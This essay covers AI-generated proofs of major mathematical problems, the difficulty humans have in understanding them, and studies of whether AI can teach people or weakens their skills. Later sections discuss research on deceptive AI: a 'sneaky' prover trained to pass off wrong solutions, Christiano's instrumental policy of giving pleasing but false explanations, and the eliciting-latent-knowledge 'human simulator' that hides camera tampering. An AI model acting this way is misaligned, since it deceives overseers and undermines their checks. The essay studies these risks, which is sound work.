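
Later that summer, people using AI systems began to publish longer proofs more hastily. On August 23 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. It showed that a six-dimensional sphere can be described consistently with complex numbers, which mathematicians had wondered about since 1947. Kakaes reported in *Transformation*, a column in Quanta Magazine, that Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed, and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly. Within about three weeks, Philip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago had written a clearer account and done enough of the calculations to convince himself. Abouzaid thought mathematicians had only just begun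 to digest the proof.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Its AI agents had shown that the equations for a flowing fluid can break down in a finite time, even if the force on the fluid is perfectly smooth. OpenAI had run 10,000 agents on the problem for 88 hours, and it published a 166-page paper and a Lean version of the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that two weeks later, James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper didn't show which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious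 re-writing", but that it didn't yet teach people much.

OpenAI had started this work after hearing rumours on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been approaching a solution with Alpöge, told NPR that OpenAI's announcement forced him to publish before he was happy with the writing. He did think his introduction contained all the key ideas. His approach came from a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026), so specialists already knew something about this route. Without the race, specialists might have had a readable paper first.

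People understood the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis much faster. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which you make *n* yes-or-no choices that must satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Most computer scientists believed that the time needed by any method would grow exponentially with *n*, though perhaps more slowly than the number of possible combinations, 2ⁿ. On October 26 OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, that a faster method exists, and Anthropic posted its own. Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Having two independent versions to compare must have helped them. An algorithm may also be easier to learn from than most proofs, because people can try it on a small example and see what each step does.

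### The Riemann hypothesis in two weeks

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the primes can stray from a simple estimate. If each whole number *x* were prime with probability 1/log *x*, you would expect about 78,627 primes below a million. There are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the estimate for the number of primes up to *n* is never off by much more than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine the error. He conjectured that all the relevant zeros lie on one line.

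Mathematicians had already worked through a smaller AI result about these zeros. In August, Claude showed that more than two thirds of them are on the line and don't coincide with one another. It wrote up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the argument. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri in September and a slight improvement by Knausgård in October.

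The full proof was far harder to absorb. Techno-Science (2026) reported that Alpöge and Claude spent about six weeks on it. On November 20, Alpöge posted 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page statement but no ordinary paper. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he said in a footnote that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He had also described a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later said the figure was a joke. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reported that he admitted the Lean code contained a lot of garbage.

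Shorter and more readable versions followed quickly. The dates and lengths here come from Techno-Science and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

| Date | Version | Length |
|---|---|---|
| November 20 | Alpöge's original Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| November 22 | Michael Rubinstein's written account (incomplete) | 265 pages |
| November 25 | Lean code rewritten to be readable | about 300,000 lines |
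| November 25 | Lean code rewritten to be compact | about 76,000 lines |
| By early December | Written account by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages |
| By early December | Written account by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages |

Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic produced the two shorter Lean versions with Claude. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 211 hours to read the compact one and about 48,000 hours to read the original. The 211 hours is probably an underestimate, since each line of compact code tends to do more. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote his account with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and several intermediate results in it still lacked a readable proof. AI also did much of the work on the two longest accounts, which no person has fully reviewed.

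Rubinstein's account explains the main argument in 15 steps. Whole numbers illustrate part of the idea. If you can divide a positive whole number by 2 twenty times without a remainder, it must be at least 2²⁰, which is just over a million. So a whole number that is this divisible but smaller than a million must be zero. The Riemann proof uses a much more sophisticated version of this conflict, between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be.

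Sergei Stepanov had used a related method in 1969 to prove a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. His argument needed a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For primes up to *X*, the chain needed about √*X* links, the same square root that appears in the hypothesis.

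Knowing this much is still far from understanding the proof. Siniša Slijepčević, whose team in Zagreb turned the whole argument into prose, told srednja.hr that at least ten accounts of the main ideas appeared within 24 hours, but that they covered only the top 15% to 20% of the proof. The rest depended on the precise construction of an object called the theta tower, which his team had to uncover layer by layer. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of prompts to keep the AI agents from getting lost. Slijepčević thinks the most valuable ideas are probably in this remaining part. His team also found that some key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whose names do not appear in the code. Readers who know this can learn from their papers.

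On the day of the announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians would probably need years to explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Alpöge expected somebody to greatly simplify the proof, probably at once. Both predictions look right so far, because the code shrank by 99.6% in five days but people's understanding has grown much more slowly. Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was very excited to have a proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

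On November 29, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, assuming three results from the literature. So the ideas are useful elsewhere, which is one sign of understanding. But a company extending a proof with AI doesn't show that a mathematician could have done so.

### Was it the mathematics or the writing?

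Many of these proofs became much easier to follow once somebody rewrote them, so much of the difficulty came from the writing. Two Lean versions of the unit distance proof can be compared fairly directly because they rely on the same two outside results. The version described in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines, while an independent version has about 33,000. A reader who saw only the longer one could easily have overestimated how complicated the mathematics was.

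Haste explains some of the bad writing and probably led to mistakes too. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's 722 papers covered 372 open problems. Retraction Watch was reporting withdrawals within two days of the papers' release, according to the references in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

AI systems also have bad writing habits. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that they often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the most interesting ones, or even obscure them. They also frequently don't explain how a result relates to earlier work. But they can do better. In First Proof, a project Tao describes, mathematicians gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts graded the answers on both writing and correctness. For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a solution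 that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

The theta tower is the best evidence that some of the difficulty lies in the mathematics. Slijepčević said that after all the rewriting, the written accounts still ran to between 500 and 1,000 pages, and the two longest exceed 1,000. But the length may reflect this particular proof rather than the Riemann hypothesis itself. Slijepčević believes a short and elegant proof exists. Mathematicians already have several attractive partial proofs, each with one or two pieces missing, and he hopes an idea buried in the AI's proof will supply a missing piece.

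A short proof can still be hard to learn from. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate a ball about an axis, every point on the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether every transformation of a certain kind, on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, must have an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero. The paper constructs a transformation that has none. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that proof checkers had accepted a formal version. Specialists can read five pages in a day, so they will need far less effort than went into the Riemann proof. But they might still be able to check every line before they can say why the construction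 works, as happened with the Jacobian counterexample.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

The year's results started an argument about what mathematics is for. Tao says that mathematicians have treated solving problems as their goal when it was only the first of five stages. After someone finds a proof, people have to verify it, explain it, digest and accept it as a community, and work it into the textbooks. In the past, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others, so the number of solved problems was a reasonable measure of how the field was doing. AI systems can now produce solutions without progress at the other stages, and Tao expects unexplained proofs to accumulate at every stage.

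Tao suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no person can explain it, even when a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete on November 20, although it was correct.

Some of his concerns already had official support. The Leiden Declaration, published on June 2 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement, makes 23 recommendations about AI, including that mathematicians disclose the tools they use, keep credit and responsibility with people, and try to find the sources behind an AI's ideas. Tracing sources is fair to the people who did the work, and the Zagreb team's discovery about Tadić and Muić shows that it can also help readers.

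Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that racing to solve famous ones as a benchmark harms mathematics, because solutions matter mainly as a means to understanding. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group to help it review and explain new results. Its members include Martin Hairer, who had signed the statement. OpenAI's announcement, as reported by NPR, said the group would not advise the company on how fast to go.

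The most hopeful reply to these critics is that AI can supply the explanations too. An AI system can rewrite a proof many times to simplify it, and Lean can check each new version for mistakes. The Riemann case strongly supports this view, because without AI, mathematicians probably would not have had a written account of the whole argument within two weeks.

Tao agrees that AI systems will probably get much better at explaining proofs, but he thinks a proof can be too polished. When people write proofs, they tend to show which parts they found hard, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, so readers can see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled with Jean Bourgain's papers and filled the margins with frustrated notes, and he credits that struggle with teaching him how Bourgain thought. If an AI makes every step look equally easy, students may read the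 whole proof and learn very little.

This seems a real risk, but papers written by people are imperfect too. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the view of Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, that finished proofs commonly leave out how people discovered them. An AI system could in principle record its false starts and say which steps were hard, if its developers wanted that enough.

A more serious problem for the optimists is that people have to read the explanations. The two longest accounts of the Riemann proof total 2,842 pages, and mathematicians haven't yet fully reviewed either. AI can write more pages in a day than a person can study in a year. Tao argues that digesting a proof is slow because it happens in a community, and that authors can encourage the process but can't do it for the community.

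The successes of 2026 also came from problems that attracted unusual attention. Tao and Lichtman worked on primitive sets, and nine mathematicians, several of them very well known, rewrote the unit distance proof. Most AI results will never have readers like that. Tao notes that the Erdős problems website had already collected dozens of AI-generated proofs by August, and that no expert had volunteered to check many of them. Some of the people who submitted these proofs said they weren't qualified to judge them either. The successes are strong evidence that people can continue to learn from AI, but they can't show that people are keeping pace, because mathematicians chose which results to work through.

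Tao would like mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks. Mathematicians tend to see such work as less prestigious, and referees get little credit for it. If AI systems keep solving the famous problems, such work may become a much larger part of what mathematicians do.

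## Can AI systems be made to teach what they know?

If AI systems get better at explaining as they get better at solving problems, people may be able to keep learning from them even as the problems become harder. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hopes AI systems will eventually be better than people at both explaining and proving. In an interview recorded before the Riemann announcement, according to HeadTopics's *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, he described how patiently language models explain things he doesn't know, even in his own field. If they can do the same for new mathematics, they could break complicated proofs into pieces that people can follow.

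There are good reasons to think AI systems can be made to teach what they know. Explaining is a skill, and developers have rapidly improved many AI skills that they could measure. A model can also write many versions of an explanation and answer as many questions as a learner has. But developers train models by scoring their attempts, and explanations are much harder to score than solutions. The proof checker Lean can determine whether a proof is correct without human judgment, while testing an explanation requires checking whether a person learned anything from it.

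### A standard for teaching

In 1988, Donald Michie, who wanted to know what chess players could learn from endgame databases, distinguished three kinds of machine learner. A weak learner's predictions improve as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as a list of rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches those rules to people, who then do better than they would have by studying the data alone. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning, including AlphaGo, in the weak category.

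The comparison with studying the data alone matters because people can learn a good deal from examples without a teacher. Researchers who use Michie's standard therefore measure

explanatory effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score with the examples alone.

The number is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm. Nobody can calculate this number for the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas, because the study had no comparison group.

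In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues reported the first experiment to apply the standard. They asked 43 students at the University of Osnabrück to imagine working in a chemistry laboratory. The students saw a list of reactions of two types, each of which turned one substance into another. They also saw ten pairs of substances, five labelled "exothermic" and five not, and had to work out what made a pair exothermic. A pair was exothermic if a chain of two reactions, of either type, led from the first substance to the second. This rule has the same structure as the rule for grandparents, with the two types of reaction in place of mothers and fathers. A program called Metagol found the rule from the same examples.

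Only one of the 22 students who tried to find the rule themselves succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly, and 5.24 after reading the program's rules. Practice may explain some of this gain, but another 21 students, who saw the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.33.

So people can struggle to find some ideas yet use them soon after a machine states them. However, the rules were only four lines long, and the students already knew the programming language they were written in. People also already understood what a grandparent is. The experiment shows that a machine can teach people something they failed to work out themselves, but not that it can teach them something no human knew.

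### Explanations that do harm

A machine's explanation can also leave people worse off than no explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that people would be less likely to rely on what they already knew. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into explanations in words and pictures. They compared 29 people who studied the explanations with 29 who saw only example positions and the correct moves.

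The explanations helped when a win was two moves away. In noughts and crosses, the rule for this is to make a move that gives you two lines, each with two of your marks and an empty square, while your opponent has no such line. Your opponent can then block only one. When the win was one move away, the explanations made no clear difference. When it was three moves away, people did worse after reading the explanations than before.

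The researchers explain this with what they call a cognitive window. A rule has to be short enough for people to take in, because someone who remembers half of it may do worse than someone using common sense. Applying the rule also has to take less effort than working out the answer from scratch. The rule for a one-move win amounts to looking for a winning move, so it saves no effort. The rule for a three-move win had seven parts when written out in full, and participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested they could manage only two to four.

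The evidence for the window is fairly weak. The researchers estimated people's limits from the same experiment they used to test the idea, and their results for a small group of students were inconclusive. Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses also showed no consistent effect. But the basic point is plausible, because most people have struggled to follow long directions from memory.

People may still be able to learn a larger idea in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, taught merging and a method of sorting to people with no background in programming. You can merge two rows of apples, each already in order of weight, by repeatedly comparing the lightest apple left in each row and taking the lighter one. People who learned to merge before they learned to sort did better than people who learned the same material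 in the opposite order. Some of them rediscovered the strategy of sorting small groups and then merging them.

In these experiments, people still had to turn the program's rules into readable English. Language models could do this far more cheaply, and in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would learn from the models' English versions. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. If any one of eight parts might be faulty, a test that divides them four and four always leaves four possibilities, which is better than the average of 6.25 left by a test that separates one part from the other seven. The researchers also checked whether people could use this idea to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

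Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples and feedback, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had started well, the experts' explanations helped with the circuits, but the models' explanations did not. The researchers found this by exploring the data afterwards, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on this result.

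The language models date from early 2025 or before, and today's models might well teach better. A more lasting lesson is that language models may be poor judges of which explanations teach people well. When the researchers had three of them grade explanations, they preferred long, well-structured ones written by models over templates that had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. Training a model to score well with these graders could therefore make it a worse teacher.

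### Writing for a weaker checker

Developers can't have a person read every explanation during training, but they can use a weaker AI model instead. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions difficult for people to check in a limited time.

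They therefore trained a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then practised two roles, earning the highest rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution in the next round, which made it harder to fool. Ideally, the verifier accepts all the helpful prover's solutions, which are correct, and no prover of the same kind can convince it that a wrong solution is correct.

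The effects carried over to people with limited time, who became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, but less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. This complicates Brown's hope, because the training that made the model better at showing people that a solution was right also made it better at hiding that a solution was wrong.

Training the model to write clearer solutions also made it less accurate, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained this way got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid the tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the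 time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method.

Kim and Lee used small models from 2023 and 2024 and didn't test whether people found the new solutions easier to check. But dividing the work makes sense, and something similar happened with the Riemann proof, which other people and AI systems rewrote after Alpöge and Claude found it.

Both methods train on problems with known answers, which research problems lack. They also aim to help people verify solutions, which requires less than understanding them. A solution is legible in this sense if people can tell whether it is correct, even if they learn nothing about how anyone could have thought of it.

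### Words for machine concepts

Clear writing may not be enough if a model uses an idea for which people have no word. In another experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students answered questions about rules for family relationships that the researchers had labelled only "p". For the rule that defined an ancestor, students who worked out its meaning answered 5.75 of the seven questions correctly on average, compared with 3.08 for those who gave it the wrong name. People who understand a rule will find it easier to name, so this doesn't show that names cause understanding. Asking students to name a rule before answering the questions didn't generally help.

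John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people and AI systems need new words to teach each other their concepts. A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only that word's numbers until it had the effect they wanted. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

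Length and variety are human ideas, so these words taught the model something about people. Teaching people an idea that came from the model is harder. In later work, Hewitt, Kim and others asked models to explain their new words in ordinary English. They tested each explanation by using it in place of the word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some of the substitutes worked on the model even though people could see no connection between them and the behaviour.

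A name can therefore identify a concept without explaining it. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for machine concepts that match no human one. They think the best candidates would be patterns that researchers can locate reliably and change with predictable effects, but whose descriptions are inconsistent or unconvincing.

So far, researchers have mostly found familiar concepts inside language models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence that models contain little else, because researchers usually search for concepts they already know.

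They also describe a method that could show how much a translation leaves out. One system describes a model's internal activity in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the description has left something out. But a good reconstruction shows only that an AI system could use the description, and a person may still not understand it.

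### A teacher that adapts to its pupil

The explanations in these experiments were mostly the same for everyone. In 2025 Been Kim and colleagues proposed agentic interpretability, in which a person learns about a model by talking to it. The model estimates what the person understands and uses this to choose what to explain next, as a good human teacher would. Kim and colleagues hope that people could use this method to learn concepts no human has yet thought of.

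There are reasons to expect this to help. The experts' explanations of circuits seemed to benefit only people who had started well, so beginners may have needed something different. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems for science should aim to meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, and also notes that different scientists may need different explanations.

*Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested a simpler way to build on what people already know. In one example, a person has learned how an AI system estimates the risk of heart disease and now has to learn how it estimates the risk of diabetes. Being overweight affects both estimates in the same way, but chest pain matters more for heart disease. Wang and colleagues showed people how the importance of each factor changed, instead of explaining the diabetes estimate from the beginning. People understood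 the second system better this way than with a separate explanation, although the comparison took more mental effort.

The researchers could decide in advance what their participants knew, because they had just taught them. A model in an open conversation would have to work out what the person knows, and its success would be hard to measure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the pupil's replies shape the lesson, so two people may get very different lessons. They also think the approach is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. A model that can work out what its pupil understands can also predict which mistakes the pupil won't notice.

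### The network that predicts the planets

Training that rewards explanations people find convincing can produce misleading ones, even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for what a model knows but people can't reliably extract from it. Alex Flint illustrates the problem in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*.

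He imagines a world that has invented machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. People record the positions of the planets for a few hundred days and train a neural network to predict where they will be next. They can score each prediction by looking at the sky, and the network becomes very accurate. Suppose that it has, in some sense, discovered the law of gravity. People would like to learn the law, but inside the network they find only an enormous collection of numbers.

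They decide to train the network to describe what makes the planets move, as well as to predict their positions. To do this, they have to score the descriptions. Nobody knows the correct law to compare them with, so they reward descriptions that are short and plausible.

Now suppose these people believe invisible spheres carry the planets. The network could use gravity to make its predictions, then describe an elegant arrangement of spheres, and be fully rewarded for both. The training would have taught it to write descriptions that people like, although they wanted descriptions of what it knows.

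Christiano calls this strategy the instrumental policy. More capable models won't necessarily avoid it, because a model that knows more about people can better predict what they will find convincing. The honest strategy may also be more complicated, because the model has to translate what it knows into words people understand, whereas under the instrumental policy it only has to work out which answer will earn the most reward. Explanations could therefore keep improving by every measure developers use without becoming more accurate.

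One reader of Flint's post doubted that the network would discover gravity, since ancient people could predict movements in the sky without knowing about it. This is a good objection, because a network might predict very well without containing a simple law for anyone to extract. But the people in the story would still have trouble finding out whether their network contained one.

Flint concludes that people need to look inside a model to tell whether it is honest, and he suggests relying more on systems that people design rather than find through training. Christiano replied that designed systems currently perform much worse. Another reader pointed out that even if people understood every part of a system at the start, it would become harder to understand after it read a book, since nobody designed what it learned.

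### Testing the pupils

For the planets, you can score a description by giving it to some people, taking the network away, and asking them to predict something new. This test, which is Michie's standard again, is better than judging how plausible the description sounds.

Suppose the description is that the sun pulls on each planet with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. A pupil who knows this can work out how long a planet four times as far from the sun as the earth is would take to go round. The sun's pull would be 16 times weaker and the orbit would be four times as large. For a circular orbit, the square of the time it takes to go round is proportional to the size of the orbit divided by the acceleration. The square of the time would therefore be 4 × 16 = 64 times as large, and the planet would take eight years. A pupil who had learned only about the spheres would have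 to guess. She would also have trouble with comets, whose paths would go straight through the spheres.

If developers rewarded the network for its pupils' results instead of their approval, a pretty but useless description would get little reward. Training this way with human pupils would be slow and expensive, so developers would probably want to use AI models for most of it. The evidence that this works is mixed. Solutions that were easier for Kirchner and colleagues' small verifier to check were also easier for people to check, but the AI graders in the circuit experiment failed to predict what people would learn. One likely reason is that the verifier was trained on problems with known answers, while the graders' ratings were only opinions.

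A description that passes the test may still differ from the method the network uses, so it may not predict how the network will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

Tests are also necessary because people are poor judges of their own understanding. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. One of several illusions of understanding they describe is that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. Asking questions about new cases can expose this illusion quickly.

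Tests are less useful against the other illusions Messeri and Crockett describe. Scientists may believe they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit their AI tools. They may also believe that a tool is neutral, although it reflects its builders' choices and the data they used. A test may miss these illusions because the person who writes it may share them. For example, astronomers who studied only what the network could predict might answer every question about orbits correctly without ever asking what the planets are made of.

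### When nobody can mark the answers

People can't write a reliable test for some questions because they don't know the answers themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses actions for which the predicted picture looks good to people. But the picture would look just as good if a thief took the diamond and made the camera show a false image. To predict that image correctly, the system must in some sense know about the tampering. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

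They could train an additional part of the system, the reporter, to answer such questions, using simple cases in which they were sure what had happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get all of these cases right. One, the direct translator, finds out what the system knows about the diamond and puts it into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

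In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. They disagree only when the video has fooled people. Then the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

New cases don't solve this problem as they did for the planets. If people can tell from the video what happened, both reporters will pass. If they can't, they don't know which answer to mark as correct. Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If someone wrongly labels a stolen diamond as safe, the human simulator makes the same mistake and scores better than the direct translator, which is penalised for its correct answer.

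People could catch some dishonest reporters by hiding a second camera. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might fool those too. They haven't shown that training would produce a human simulator, but they argue that good results on the simple cases don't rule it out.

The same difficulty arises in real situations. An auditor can check what a bank statement says more easily than whether the money is there. A doctor can hear a cough but can't directly observe everything the immune system is doing. Some answers also take too long to check. People can check an AI system's forecast for tomorrow by waiting a day, but if they ask whether a plan will turn out well in fifty years, they will have to decide whether to follow the plan long before they can check the answer.

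## Does relying on AI weaken people's ability to learn from it?

Even a good explanation helps only people who know enough to follow it. A number theorist can learn a lot from a clear account of the Riemann proof, but most other people couldn't follow the first page. In the experiment with faulty circuits, the experts' explanations seemed to help only participants who had started well. Learning from AI systems therefore depends on having people who already know a good deal, and using AI could reduce their number. Experts may lose skills they no longer practise, which researchers call deskilling. Beginners may never acquire those skills if a machine does the exercises that would have taught them.

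### When the machine does the exercise

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils learning mathematics. According to PsyPost, the experiment took place in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised with a GPT-4 chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a GPT-4 chatbot with instructions designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI. The pupils later had to work without AI.

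Pupils with the plain chatbot got 48% higher marks in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower marks in the exam, when they no longer had access to it. If pupils without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, those who had practised with the plain chatbot would have averaged about 50. The version with safeguards raised practice marks by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. But pupils who used it made no comparable gain in the exam, so marks for work done with AI were a very poor guide to what pupils had learned.

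Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used the plain chatbot as a crutch. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Hamsa Bastani said she worries that people who do this won't build the skills they need to use AI well later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults with some expertise. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that kept counting while other parts of the program ran. Half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

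The programmers who used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, InfoQ (2026) reported. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned more. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The difference in time wasn't statistically significant.

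The AI group also rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, so they didn't completely have the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett warned about.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
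| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find mistakes or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So even the people who used the assistant well didn't clearly learn more than people who had no assistant.

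These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks about concepts may be more curious or more able, and might have done well anyway. The programmers were also told to finish as fast as possible, which would tempt them to let the assistant write the code. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the people who learned less would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

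It was hard even to find people who would work without AI. In an early trial, 35% of participants in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about 25% did, despite a clear warning.

### Does the AI explain, or do the work?

The same pattern appears in other experiments that *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and found that it raised their scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the class. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while people who had used it to write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

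In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's work at first but made their later unaided work worse, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Fan and colleagues found in an experiment with 117 participants that ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards.

In all these comparisons, the participants chose for themselves whether to ask for explanations or answers. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which version each pupil got, so keener pupils couldn't choose the better one. Its results point the same way, so I think the difference between having AI explain the work and having AI do it is probably real. But the safeguards in that experiment mostly prevented harm rather than teaching pupils anything extra.

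Two school trials of AI tutors, both published in 2026, gave very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Gemini's Guided Learning feature raised pupils' results by about 0.26 standard deviations. The classes were in 12 schools, and the country's Ministry of Education supported the trial, according to Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

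Google equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is large partly because typical progress there is small, as the conversion implies that a pupil gains only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. In more than 90% of their conversations, pupils tried to understand a concept rather than just asking for answers. Google was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

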